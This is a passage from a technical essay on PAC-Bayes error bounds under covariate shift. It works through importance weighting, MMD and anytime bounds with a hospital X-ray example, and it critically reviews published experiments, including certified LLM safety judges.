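With $n$ inputs from each distribution and a kernel between 0 and $K$, the bound is

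$$R_T(\rho) \le \frac{1}{\gamma}\hat R_S(\rho) + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi) + \ln(2/\delta)}{2\gamma(1-\gamma)n} + \widehat{\mathrm{MMD}} + 2\sqrt{\frac{K}{n}}\Big(2 + \sqrt{\ln(4/\delta)}\Big).$$

Shift adds to the complexity term, and the engineers can compute every term. The last term is 0.08 when $K = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and there are 10,000 X-rays from each hospital.

They cannot check the smoothness assumption. With the usual Gaussian kernel, every function in the class is continuous. But the expected 0–1 loss jumps at the classifier's decision boundary unless both labels are equally likely there, so few real classifiers satisfy the assumption exactly. Without it, the bound needs another error term that nobody can observe. The proof doesn't use overlap, so extending the error rates to kinds of X-rays that the first hospital never sees relies only on smoothness.

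The MMD is also the same for every classifier, so training cannot reduce it. In the three-region example, take a kernel that is 1 for two X-rays from the same region and 0 otherwise. The MMD is then $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.4^2} \approx 0.65$, which gives a bound of 0.74 before sampling error. If the engineers knew that this classifier's loss function has norm 0.415, they could multiply the MMD by 0.415 and lower the bound to 0.36.

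### When one number is enough

The table gives each bound's value in the three-region example before any sampling error. The target risk is 0.24 for both posteriors.

| Bound | Effect of shift on the complexity term | Required besides the two samples | One classifier | Independent mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight per example | Multiplies | Every weight | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Improved additive | Adds | Target labels, for $\lambda_\rho$ | 0.24 | 0.24 |
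| Improved additive, with $\lambda_\rho$ limited | Adds | $\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$ | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Joint error times $\beta_\infty$ | Multiplies | $B$ | 0.475 | 0.255 |
| Joint error with $\beta_2$ | Multiplies | $\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$ | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| MMD | Adds | A smooth expected loss | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Germain and colleagues write that the 2016 bound is tighter than the additive one unless disagreement and joint error are both higher on the target, but their comparison replaces $\lambda_\rho$ with its Hölder limit. With the actual $\lambda_\rho$, the additive bound can be tighter, as it is here, though computing $\lambda_\rho$ requires target labels.

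The single classifier's bound rises from 0.24 to 0.475 because $\beta_\infty$ multiplies every error by 5, including errors on outpatients, whose true weight is 0.29. If the engineers trust their individual weights, they have no reason to accept the looser bound. But if they know only that no weight exceeds 5, then 0.475 is the best limit they can get from the source risk, because the classifier's error rate at the second hospital would be exactly 0.475 if every image it misclassifies were five times as common there.

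Such a cap can be known even when the weights are not. If a share $\alpha$ of the source data comes from the target distribution, no weight can exceed $1/\alpha$. In the X-ray task that Breitholtz and Johansson built, about one source image in eleven came from the target collection, so the largest weight was about 11. The cap is useful when the archive doesn't record which images these are. If it does, testing the classifier on them directly is better, because they are labelled target data. For a fixed classifier, the cap also gives a limit on error that holds at every hospital whose weights stay below the cap, even before any of them has supplied an X-ray.

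Engineers with rough weights can use the weights and the disagreement together. Under covariate shift and overlap, Germain and colleagues note that

$$R_T(\rho) = \tfrac12 d_T(\rho) + \mathbb{E}_S\big[w(x)\,r(z)^2\big],$$

so only the joint error needs weighting. With the faulty estimates of 1.9 for ward patients and 4.2 for intensive care, weighting the full loss underestimates the target risk by 0.024. With independent mistakes, weighting only the joint error halves this to 0.012. For a single classifier there is no disagreement to measure, and the error stays at 0.024.

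## Neural networks, learned priors and how tight the bounds are

The hospital example uses a KL divergence of 50. A neural network trained in the ordinary way can easily have a divergence in the tens of thousands, which would make every bound in the example vacuous. The usual remedy is to use some of the labelled data to choose the prior. Breitholtz and Johansson did this for image classifiers under covariate shift and computed four bounds in full.

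### How far training moves a network

For a network with $p$ parameters, the prior and posterior are usually Gaussians that add independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every parameter. Call their centres $v_\pi$ and $v_\rho$. At a parameter vector $\theta$, the logarithm of the ratio of posterior to prior density is

$$\frac{\|\theta - v_\pi\|^2 - \|\theta - v_\rho\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

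Averaged over draws from the posterior, the first squared distance is $p\sigma^2 + \|v_\rho - v_\pi\|^2$ and the second is $p\sigma^2$. The number of parameters cancels, leaving

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi) = \frac{\|v_\rho - v_\pi\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.03$, a divergence of 50 allows training to move the centre a distance of 0.3. One of the networks in the experiments below has two hidden layers of 600 units and about 977,000 parameters. If training changes each parameter by 0.01, the centre moves by 9.9 and the divergence is about 54,000. Centring the prior on the network's random starting values instead of zero removes the length of the starting vector from the formula, but the divergence still depends on how far training moves the parameters from those values. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) centres its prior at zero, so its bound depends on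 the squared length of the whole parameter vector.

A larger $\sigma$ lowers the divergence, but each draw from the posterior disturbs the network more. Even at $\sigma = 0.03$, the noise moves the 977,000 parameters a distance of about 30, a hundred times the 0.3 that the posterior's centre can move from the prior's at a divergence of 50. For the bound to be tight despite this noise, the network's error must hardly change in most directions around the trained parameters. Regions like this are called flat minima. Alquier points out that flatter minima lead to tighter bounds, and gives this as one reason why PAC-Bayes bounds can be tight for deep learning.

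### A prior learned from part of the data

The prior must not depend on the examples used to compute the bound, but other labelled examples can shape it. Amiran Ambroladze and colleagues used this freedom in 2007, and Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues later developed a version for neural networks. Breitholtz and Johansson follow that version:

1. Split the labelled source data at random. A share $\alpha$ is for the prior and the rest is for the bound.
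2. Train a randomly initialised network on the prior's share for one epoch, which is one pass through the data. Its parameters are $v_\pi$.
3. Continue from there on all the labelled data, for up to five epochs. The parameters are now $v_\rho$.
4. Place Gaussians with the same $\sigma$ on $v_\pi$ and $v_\rho$.
5. Compute the bound on the $(1-\alpha)n$ examples that the prior never saw.

The third step may use the examples used to compute the bound, because a posterior can depend on the data in any way. The first epoch moves the parameters most of the way from their random initial values to useful ones, and the bound penalises only the distance they move afterwards.

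Suppose the first hospital's classifier has a divergence of 1,000 from an uninformed prior. With 10,000 X-rays and a largest weight of 5, the weighted Bernoulli-KL bound is 1.02, which is vacuous. If the engineers use 3,000 of the X-rays to learn a prior and this lowers the divergence to 50, the bound computed on the other 7,000 is 0.40. With the same divergence and all 10,000 X-rays, the bound would be 0.373. A larger $\alpha$ gives a better prior but leaves fewer examples for the bound. In the experiments, using some data for the prior gave tighter bounds than using none, but the bounds grew again when $\alpha$ was large.

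If training stops after the second step, the divergence is zero and the bound amounts to an ordinary test on held-out data. So a bound with a learned prior may be tight mostly because of the held-out examples, with PAC-Bayes theory contributing very little.

### Four bounds on two image tasks

Breitholtz and Johansson built two binary tasks in which covariate shift and overlap hold by design. The first mixes MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with MNIST-M, which blends those digits with patches of photographs. The classifier must tell digits 0–4 from 5–9. In the source data, MNIST-M supplies 1/12 of the zeros, 2/12 of the ones and so on up to 10/12 of the nines. The remaining images form the target data. A zero from MNIST-M therefore has a weight of $(11/12)/(1/12) = 11$, and a zero from MNIST has a weight of 1/11.

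The second task is to predict whether a chest X-ray has no finding, using images from two public collections, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14. The source contains CheXpert and 20% of ChestX-ray14, 246,072 images in all. The target is the remaining 89,696 images from ChestX-ray14. The largest weight is again about 11.

The two tasks differ greatly in how hard they make reweighting. In the digit task, the weights take many values and their second moment is only 2.9, so the effective sample size is about a third of the source sample size. In the X-ray task, every source image from ChestX-ray14 has a weight of about 11 and every CheXpert image has a weight of zero, so the weighted empirical risk is the error rate on the 22,424 ChestX-ray14 images in the source sample. The complexity term is consistent with this, because dividing 246,072 by the largest weight gives 22,424. The weighted bound is therefore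 the same as an ordinary linear PAC-Bayes bound on a small labelled sample from the target, and the X-ray results provide little evidence about reweighting itself.

Breitholtz and Johansson tested the small convolutional network LeNet-5, the fully connected network with 977,000 parameters, and the much deeper convolutional network ResNet50, each with five random seeds. For every network, they computed the linear importance-weighted bound, the additive and multiplicative bounds of Germain and colleagues, and the MMD bound.

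All four bounds were vacuous on both tasks without learned priors, which is unsurprising given the formula for the divergence. If the fully connected network had the divergence of 54,000 given above, the complexity term of the linear bound on the X-ray data would be at least 0.44 without weights, and about 4.8 when multiplied by the largest weight.

With learned priors, some of the bounds became tight:

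| Bound | Result with a learned prior | Main source of looseness |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Tightest overall | Needs target labels for the change in joint error |
| Importance-weighted | Close behind, and the tightest without target labels | Largest weight times the KL divergence |
| Multiplicative | Generally looser than these two | Largest weight times both joint error and divergence |
| MMD | Initially dominated by the distance between the inputs | That distance, which training cannot reduce |

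Engineers could not use the additive bound's advantage, because Breitholtz and Johansson computed the bound using target labels for the sake of analysis. When the divergence was small, the term that needs those labels could be a significant part of the bound.

The lead may also partly reflect how they searched for the bounds' free parameters. For the importance-weighted bound they tried seven values of $\gamma$, but only 0.5 and 0.99 are of much use. The other five are at most 0.1, so they multiply the empirical risk by ten or more. With a weighted risk of 0.2 on the X-ray task and 30% of the data used for the prior, $\gamma = 0.99$ gives a good bound of 0.22 at a divergence of zero. At a divergence of 100, the best bound on the grid is 0.41, although $\gamma = 0.9$ would give 0.26. The grid for the additive bound included settings equivalent to a $\gamma$ of about 0.8 and 0.95. With a finer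 grid, the importance-weighted bound would have risen more slowly during training.

The values are also estimates of the bounds rather than strict certificates. Breitholtz and Johansson approximated the average over the posterior with five pairs of sampled networks and added no term for the approximation error. With ten independent draws, Hoeffding's inequality alone would allow an error of up to 0.48 at 99% confidence. The true error is probably far smaller, because networks drawn from a narrow posterior behave similarly, but a strict certificate would need many more draws. The MMD values also lack a correction for sampling error.

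In these experiments, engineers could not use the bound to decide when to stop training. The bound and the target error were lowest at different points, because the divergence from the prior grows during training even while the network is still improving. The results were more encouraging for choosing between architectures, since networks with lower target error tended to have lower bounds, but Breitholtz and Johansson consider this inconclusive. In a smaller test with ResNet50 and one seed, larger X-ray images reduced the target error without consistently reducing the bound.

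Breitholtz and Johansson treated the weights as exact, so they did not measure how much estimating the density ratio would add to the bound. They warn that even a small error in the weights could substantially affect the bound.

### Does weighting change the trained network?

The networks in these experiments were trained on the source data without density-ratio weights, which were used only to compute the bound. Weighting the training loss as well can make surprisingly little difference for neural networks.

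Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the class weights clearly affected how often the network answered "dog". After 1,000 epochs, networks trained with very different class weights agreed with one another about as much as networks that differed only in their random seed. Byrd and Lipton found the same pattern when they fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise paraphrases.

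A linear model shows why. If some boundary separates the two classes perfectly, scaling up the model's parameters can always lower the loss, without trading an error on one example against an error on another. Daniel Soudry and colleagues had proved that gradient descent then converges to the boundary with the widest margin. This boundary depends on where the examples lie, so reweighting them does not move it. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) extended the theory to deep networks. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) adds that weights can still matter when training stops after finitely many steps, because they affect the margin and the balance between source and target. The results of a replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), agree with the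 original finding.

The weights still matter to the certificate. They correct the estimate of the target risk for whatever network the engineers train, and the bound holds however they train it. Suppose the hospital's network fits all 10,000 X-rays perfectly, so that the weighted and unweighted empirical risks are both zero. With a divergence of 50, the Bernoulli-KL bound is still about 0.006 for the first hospital and 0.029 for the second, because the largest weight multiplies the uncertainty left by the sample.

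Byrd and Lipton also found that a penalty on the squared size of the parameters restores some of the effect of weighting, whereas dropout, which switches off random units during training, does not. They were puzzled that the effect of the weights depends on the strength of this penalty. The training objective derived from the weighted PAC-Bayes bound contains the same kind of penalty, and the sample size, the largest weight and $\gamma$ determine its strength.

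### Large pretrained models

In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bound for a three-layer network on MNIST. Bounds now exist for language models with billions of parameters. These apply the idea behind learned priors on a much larger scale, using the pretrained model as the starting point and penalising only the change that fine-tuning makes to it.

Most of these bounds measure the size of the model update in bits. If the update can be stored in $L$ bits, a suitable prior gives it a probability of about $2^{-L}$. A posterior that puts all its mass on this update then has a divergence of about $L \ln 2$ from the prior, so each bit adds about 0.69 to the divergence. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) explains that even a very large model can have a strong guarantee if it has low empirical risk and a small compressed size. However, the guarantee covers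 only the compressed model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a well-known bound for LLaMA 2 applies to a version with 2-bit parameters and not necessarily to the original. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) instead leaves the parameters unchanged and learns only a prompt, using informative priors because the number of possible prompts is enormous.

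Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, certify models that label the outputs of other models as safe or unsafe. LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model. On a dataset of 300,567 examples, encoding its updates took at least 800,000 bits, or a divergence of over 550,000, and every bound was vacuous. The smallest version of their method trains one number for each of a model's 32 layers, stores each in two bits and adds a single 16-bit scale. This comes to 80 bits and a divergence of about 63, close to the value in the hospital example. On the same dataset, their method gave bounds on the error rate between 0.169 and 0.226 across five models, with test error 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than LoRA's. On another dataset, 792 examples were enough for a non-vacuous bound.

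*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives accuracy guarantees for a four-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming, general knowledge or database queries. The method first trains a large update without constraints, then trains a tiny one to imitate it. The final updates take between 3,400 and 8,000 bits, and with more than 400,000 training problems in each domain, the guaranteed accuracy is within 6 to 11 percentage points of the measured accuracy.

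Neither guarantee extends to a new distribution. Lamb and colleagues do not cover distribution shift, so a change in the monitored model, its system prompt or its users' prompts requires a new labelled sample. Zhu and colleagues report guarantees for models tested outside their training domain, all non-vacuous across twelve combinations. These guarantees use graded answers from the target domain and a model fixed beforehand, so the result is a held-out test with no complexity term. With 4,096 problems and 64 answers to each, the correction is about 0.024. When a program can grade any answer, target labels are easy to get and there is little reason to reweight source data.

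Work that addresses shift has mostly dealt with other kinds of model. Enabe and Provasi combine a PAC-Bayes bound with a learned density ratio but test the method on tabular data. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) builds on the domain adaptation bounds of Germain and colleagues to adjust forecasting models. *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (2026) argues that existing domain adaptation theory is insufficient for analysing the error of pretrained models.

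The main obstacle to a weighted bound is obtaining the weights, not the size of the model. A safety judge with an 80-bit update, 28,984 labelled examples and an empirical error of 0.15 has an ordinary Bernoulli-KL bound of about 0.18. If the weighted error were also 0.15 and the largest weight were 11, as in the image tasks, the weighted bound would be about 0.26. But prompts and responses have no known mixing proportions, and their density ratio is at least as hard to estimate as that of X-rays.

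A surrogate could extend such a bound to a model that nobody has compressed. *Bound to Disagree* bounds the risk of a large model $f$ by the risk of a simpler model $h$ plus the rate at which the two disagree, and tests this on networks including GPT-2. It assumes a single distribution, but for the 0–1 loss the same inequality holds on the target,

$$R_T(f) \le R_T(h) + \Pr_{x \sim T}[f(x) \ne h(x)],$$

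because $f$ can be wrong only where $h$ is wrong or the two differ. Unlabelled target inputs are enough to estimate the disagreement, and only the simpler model needs a weighted bound. If that bound is 0.26 and the two models disagree on at most 5% of target inputs, the large model's error rate is at most 0.31.

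## Bounds that hold at every sample size, and their coverage on real data

The bounds so far assume that the engineers fix the number of labelled X-rays in advance. But radiologists may deliver labels in batches, and the engineers may recompute the bound after each batch and stop once it is low enough. An anytime bound allows this because it holds at every sample size simultaneously with probability at least $1-\delta$. Enabe and Provasi proved one for weighted risks and tested it on bank and census data, where it often fell below the true error rate.

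### Checking the bound after every batch

A 95% bound computed from 10,000 X-rays fails in at most 5% of archives. So does one computed from 11,000, but the two can fail in different archives, so the chance that at least one fails can be as high as 10%. With 20 independent checks that each fail 5% of the time, the chance of at least one failure is 64%. Checks on a growing archive share most of their data, so the real chance is lower, but it still rises with the number of checks.

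For a single fixed model and Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the bound fails at some sample size rises to 1. Hoeffding's margin at $\delta = 0.05$ is $1.22/\sqrt{n}$. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a classical result about averages, the gap between the sample average and its mean keeps returning to nearly $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln\ln n/n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the losses. This eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of $1/\sqrt{n}$. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) explains that, because of this law, a bound valid at every sample size can tighten no faster than $\sqrt{\ln\ln n/n}$. The double logarithm grows so slowly that the failure the law guarantees may not come until after hundreds of millions of X-rays. But the engineers' stopping rule favours moments when the empirical risk is low by luck, which is when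 the bound is most likely to fail.

Checking the bound repeatedly does not invalidate it while the labelled sample and the density ratio stay fixed, because the bound holds for all posteriors simultaneously. Enabe and Provasi give checkpoint selection during training as one reason to use an anytime bound, but checkpoint selection requires such a bound only if the labelled sample grows.

### Epochs and failure budgets

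Enabe and Provasi divide the sample sizes into epochs of increasing length. For a minimum size $n_{\min}$ and a base $b > 1$, epoch $k$ runs from $n_{\min}b^k$ up to, but not including, $n_{\min}b^{k+1}$. With $n_{\min} = 100$ and $b = 2$, the epochs are 100–199, 200–399, 400–799 and so on. Each epoch receives a share of the permitted failure probability,

$$\delta_k = \delta\,\frac{b-1}{b^{k+1}}, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\delta_k = \delta,$$

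and divides it equally among its $N_k$ sample sizes. The ordinary theorem then applies at each size with failure probability $\delta_k/N_k$. By a union bound, the probability of a failure at any size is at most the sum of all these budgets, which is $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $n \ge n_{\min}$ and every posterior,

$$R_{\hat w}(\rho) \le \hat R_{\hat w}(\rho) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi) + \ln(1/\delta_k) + \ln N_k + \ln n + 2}{2n-1}},$$

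where $k$ is the epoch that contains $n$. As in their fixed-size theorem, the weighted loss must not exceed 1, and otherwise the largest weight multiplies the square root. The inequality holds at all sizes together, so it also holds at whichever size the engineers stop.

Enabe and Provasi describe the overhead of holding at every sample size as of order $\sqrt{\ln\ln n}$, but the way they divide $\delta$ makes it larger. Each sample size in epoch $k$ receives about $\delta/(n_{\min}b^{2k+1})$, and $n_{\min}b^k$ is within a factor $b$ of $n$, so the numerator grows by about $2\ln n - \ln n_{\min}$. At $n = 1{,}000$, for example, the epoch's 800 sizes share $\delta/16$, which adds $\ln 16 + \ln 800 \approx 9.5$. With a divergence of 50 and $\delta = 0.05$, the complexity term rises from 0.176 to 0.189. At a million examples the addition to the numerator is 23.3, whereas $\ln\ln n$ is only 2.6.

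The epochs give no advantage here, because giving each sample size a share of the failure probability proportional to $1/n^2$ would loosen the bound by about the same amount. In other problems, splitting the failure probability over every sample size can mean that many more observations are needed. In an example from *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022), this approach needed 880 observations to establish that a mean was positive, compared with 246 for a method designed for continuous monitoring. Splitting loosens the PAC-Bayes bound less because the divergence of 50 makes up most of the numerator.

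Reducing the added term to an iterated logarithm requires using the epochs differently, through a technique called stitching that Howard and colleagues developed in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018). A single inequality must cover all the sample sizes in an epoch, so that the epoch's failure probability is not divided by $N_k$. The failure probability allotted to each epoch must also shrink more slowly with $k$. *Time-Uniform Confidence Spheres for Means of Random Vectors* (2023) makes it proportional to $1/(k+1)^2$, which adds only about $2\ln(k+1)$ to the numerator. Since $k$ grows like $\ln n$, this term grows like $\ln\ln n$.

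### Bounds from supermartingales

Many PAC-Bayes bounds can be made to hold at every sample size without splitting $\delta$. Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, replace Markov's inequality in the proof with Ville's inequality, which applies to non-negative supermartingales. These are non-negative random sequences whose expected next value, given the past, is never higher than the current value. If such a sequence starts at 1, the probability that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. For example, a gambler's wealth in a fair game without borrowing is a non-negative supermartingale, so a gambler who starts with one pound has at most a 5% chance of ever holding twenty.

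For a loss between 0 and 1 and a fixed $\lambda > 0$, the relevant sequence for a model $h$ is

$$M_n(h) = \exp\Big(\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(R_S(h) - \ell(h,z_i)\big) - \frac{\lambda^2 n}{8}\Big).$$

Each new example multiplies $M_n$ by a factor whose expected value is at most 1, by the same lemma of Hoeffding that gives the fixed-size bound. Averaging over the prior preserves this property. Ville's inequality and the usual change of measure then give, for every $n$ and every posterior,

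$$R_S(\rho) \le \hat R_S(\rho) + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda n} + \frac{\lambda}{8}.$$

This is the fixed-size linear bound, now valid at every sample size without becoming looser, but no single value of $\lambda$ suits all sizes. With $\lambda$ tuned for 1,000 examples and a divergence of 50, the terms added to the empirical risk total 0.163 at 1,000 examples and 0.090 at 10,000. The best $\lambda$ for 10,000 examples would give 0.051.

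Chugg and colleagues also average the sequence over $\lambda$, which removes the need to choose one. The average is still a supermartingale. If $\lambda$ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4, working out the integral gives

$$R_S(\rho) \le \hat R_S(\rho) + \sqrt{\frac{n+1}{2n^2}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi) + \ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \tfrac12\ln(n+1)\Big)}$$

for all sample sizes at once. The table compares the amounts that each method adds to the empirical risk, for a divergence of 50 and $\delta = 0.05$.

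| Method | Proved for | $n = 1{,}000$ | $n = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAllester's bound | One size, fixed in advance | 0.176 | 0.057 |
| Epoch budgets | Every size from 100 | 0.189 | 0.062 |
| Stitching | Every size | 0.246 | 0.063 |
| Supermartingale, $\lambda$ tuned for 1,000 | Every size | 0.163 | 0.090 |
| Supermartingale, averaged over $\lambda$ | Every size | 0.168 | 0.054 |

The averaged bound is tighter than McAllester's at both sizes, even though it holds at every sample size simultaneously. Whenever McAllester's complexity term is below 1, it is larger than the averaged bound's, and when it is 1 or more, McAllester's bound is trivially true. The $\ln n$ in the numerator of McAllester's bound therefore makes it hold at every sample size simultaneously too, so the extra terms in Enabe and Provasi's theorem are unnecessary.

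Stitching does badly at 1,000 examples because Chugg and colleagues' version rounds the sample size down to a power of 2, so 1,000 counts as 512. At 1,024 examples its term drops to 0.175. A smaller base reduces the loss from rounding but increases the logarithmic term. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* notes that bounds with the iterated-logarithm rate tend to be looser at practical sample sizes.

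The expected value of $e^{n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R_S(h)\,\|\,R_S(h))}$ grows with $n$, so this sequence is not a supermartingale and the Bernoulli-KL bound needs a different argument. Chugg and colleagues show that a bound computed with a size $n_0$ fixed in advance stays valid for all larger samples, as long as $n_0$ remains in the formula. They also use a betting argument to recover a 2023 theorem of Jang and colleagues. The theorem implies that the Bernoulli-KL bound holds at every sample size if we replace $\ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)$ with about $\ln(\pi\sqrt{n}/\delta)$, where $\pi$ is 3.14. This adds only 0.45 to the numerator. For the two hospitals, with exact weights and 10,000 X-rays, the bound rises from 0.373 to 0.374, whereas the epoch budgets would raise it to 0.390.

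The logarithmic smoothing bound holds at every sample size without modification. Its exponential moment is a product of independent factors that each have expected value 1 after normalisation, so Ville's inequality applies directly. The value of 0.351 in the hospital example, the lowest there, is therefore already an anytime bound.

Supermartingales also let the engineers change the weights as data arrive. The ratio is fixed in the theorem of Enabe and Provasi, but Chugg and colleagues allow the loss function to change from one example to the next, provided its choice depends only on earlier data. The engineers could therefore refit the ratio between batches if all the weights stay below a cap chosen in advance. The bound would then apply to the average of the risks under the successive ratios.

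No anytime bound of this kind accounts for bias in the density ratios, and a stopping rule can make the resulting error worse. With the faulty weights from the earlier example, engineers who label X-rays until the Bernoulli-KL bound falls below 0.23 will very probably reach that threshold, even though the true target risk is 0.24.

### A bank and five pairs of states

Enabe and Provasi first tested their bounds with exact weights, in the Gaussian example at a shift of 0.5. The fixed-size bounds were above the true risk in more than 99% of 200 samples of 10,000 inputs each. They then monitored the anytime bound from 100 to 1,000 inputs in 100 trials and found no failures. Both results support the part of the theory that deals with sampling error.

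The tests on real data used two public collections. Bank Marketing contains 45,211 records of a Portuguese bank's telephone campaigns between 2008 and 2010, and the task is to predict whether a client subscribes. The first 18 months form the source and months 25 to 33 the target. The other five splits come from 2018 US census records, where a classifier trained on one state predicts incomes in another. Their source samples contain 99,000 to 196,000 people, and their target samples 4,900 to 42,500. All six shifts were already present in the data, so nobody knows the true density ratio.

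On each split, the authors estimated the density ratio with their constrained network and trained a classifier with two hidden layers of 128 units. They then froze all but the last layer and placed a Gaussian posterior on its parameters, so the guarantee covers randomness in the last layer only. For the bound, they clipped the density-ratio weights at 5, so its scaling factor is 5. They set the success criteria in advance and repeated the whole procedure with ten random seeds.

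Weighted training reduced the target error on four of the five state pairs, by 1.4% to 5.9% of its unweighted value. From Florida to Alaska, it increased the error by 1.9% to 5.9%, depending on which constraints the network used. The other four pairs each passed the paper's 1% threshold under at least one of three versions of the network, which is a slightly generous test.

The comparison with older ratio estimators is less informative. At default settings, KLIEP and uLSIF produced nearly constant weights, with effective sample sizes about 97% of the actual ones, so training with them was practically unweighted. The constrained network met the criterion against each of them on five of six splits, but the criterion allowed its error to be up to 2% higher than theirs. Logistic regression trained to tell source from target was a stronger baseline, with an effective sample size between 9% and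 28% of the actual one. The constrained network had a lower error than this baseline on five splits, but the comparison used the network's best version for each split.

### Coverage on the six splits

Coverage here is the share of runs in which the bound was at least as large as the error on held-out target data. A valid 95% bound should have coverage of about 0.95 or more on every split. Enabe and Provasi required a median coverage of 0.90 across the six splits.

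| Split | Change in label frequency | Fixed-size coverage | Anytime coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York to Vermont | Little or none | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Texas to Wyoming | Little or none | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| California to New York | Little or none | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Florida to Alaska | 0.06 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| California to South Dakota | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.767 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.025 |

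The median fixed-size bound was 0.298, well below the 0.5 of a coin toss. But its median coverage was 0.70, so it failed the test, and the authors reported this without relaxing their criterion. The anytime bound passed with a median coverage of 1.00, although it too failed on two splits, one of them almost completely.

The anytime figures also overstate how often the guarantee held, because they count each combination of seed and sample size separately, while an anytime guarantee requires a run to succeed at all its sizes. The sizes doubled from 1,000 up to 32,000 where the data allowed. From California to South Dakota, 14 of the 60 combinations failed. With six sizes per seed, at least three of the ten seeds must have had a failure, so at most 70% of the runs met the guarantee. On Bank Marketing, only one of 40 combinations succeeded, so no run met the guarantee.

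As Enabe and Provasi explain, coverage rose from 0.40 to 1.00 for Florida and Alaska because smaller samples and the extra penalty for the epochs made the anytime bounds looser. The experiments used the whole budget $\delta_k$ at each tested size instead of dividing it among all the sizes in the epoch. This is valid for the tested sizes because each falls in a different epoch, but the guarantee does not cover the sizes in between.

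### Why the bounds failed

Enabe and Provasi attribute the failures to label shift. They think the probability of a label given the input changed between source and target, so the density ratio of the inputs was the wrong correction. Consistent with this, coverage falls as the change in label frequency grows. The three failing splits are the three with the largest changes, which would have a 1 in 120 chance of happening if the two were unrelated.

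However, label frequency is a poor measure of whether covariate shift holds. Suppose that 5% of outpatients, 20% of ward patients and 60% of intensive-care patients have pneumonia at both hospitals. Pneumonia then appears in 13.5% of the X-rays at the first hospital and 37% at the second, only because the second treats more severe cases. The label frequency changes by 0.235, more than in any of the state pairs, but covariate shift holds exactly and the bound with the true weights is valid. Covariate shift can also fail while the label frequency stays the same, because changes in the label probabilities for different kinds of input can cancel.

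The reported bounds also omit two errors that could cause the same failures even under perfect covariate shift. They leave out the ratio bias, which appears in the theorem but could not be calculated without the true ratio, and the error from clipping, for which they include no missing-mass correction.

On Bank Marketing, subscribers make up 8.7% of the source and 50.6% of the target. Under covariate shift, the true weights of the source's subscribers would have to average $0.506/0.087 \approx 5.8$, which is above the cap of 5. With clipped weights, subscribers can contribute at most $5 \times 0.087 = 0.435$ to the weighted sample, whatever the network learned. So even if the paper's claim about label shift on this split is wrong, the weighted sample would contain too few subscribers. A classifier trained mostly on people who declined is likely to make many of its errors on subscribers.

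From Florida to Alaska, the label frequency changed by only 0.06, but weighted training made the classifier worse, and the constrained network did worse than the nearly constant weights of KLIEP and uLSIF. A badly estimated density ratio could explain these results. Weighting helped most from California to South Dakota, but coverage there was still only 0.30, so weights that improve a classifier are evidently not always good enough to certify it.

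Six splits are too few to separate these causes, particularly since a large change in labels probably often accompanies a large change in inputs, which brings larger weights, more clipping and a ratio that is harder to estimate. The three splits with full coverage are also weak evidence that the weights help, because an unweighted bound may cover the error just as well if a classifier's error is similar in both states.

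Two further checks would help. Under covariate shift, the true weights reproduce the target's label frequency, since $T(y=1) = \mathbb{E}_S[w(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{y=1\}]$. Enabe and Provasi had target labels for testing, so they could compare the two sides using their estimated weights, before and after clipping. A mismatch could come from either a poor ratio estimate or a change in the label probabilities, but a gap that appeared only after clipping would suggest that the cap caused it. The second check is to create an artificial target by resampling source records with known weights, then run the same estimator, clipping and bound on it. Covariate shift holds by construction on this target, so label shift could not explain a failure there.

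## What the guarantee does not cover

The guarantee assumes that the probability of a label given the input is the same in the source and target data. Enabe and Provasi suspect that their bounds failed on bank and census data because this probability had changed. The same could happen at the second hospital. The guarantee also requires overlap between the source and target distributions, independent examples, and a target distribution that stays the same. It bounds only the average error rate.

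### When the same X-ray means something else

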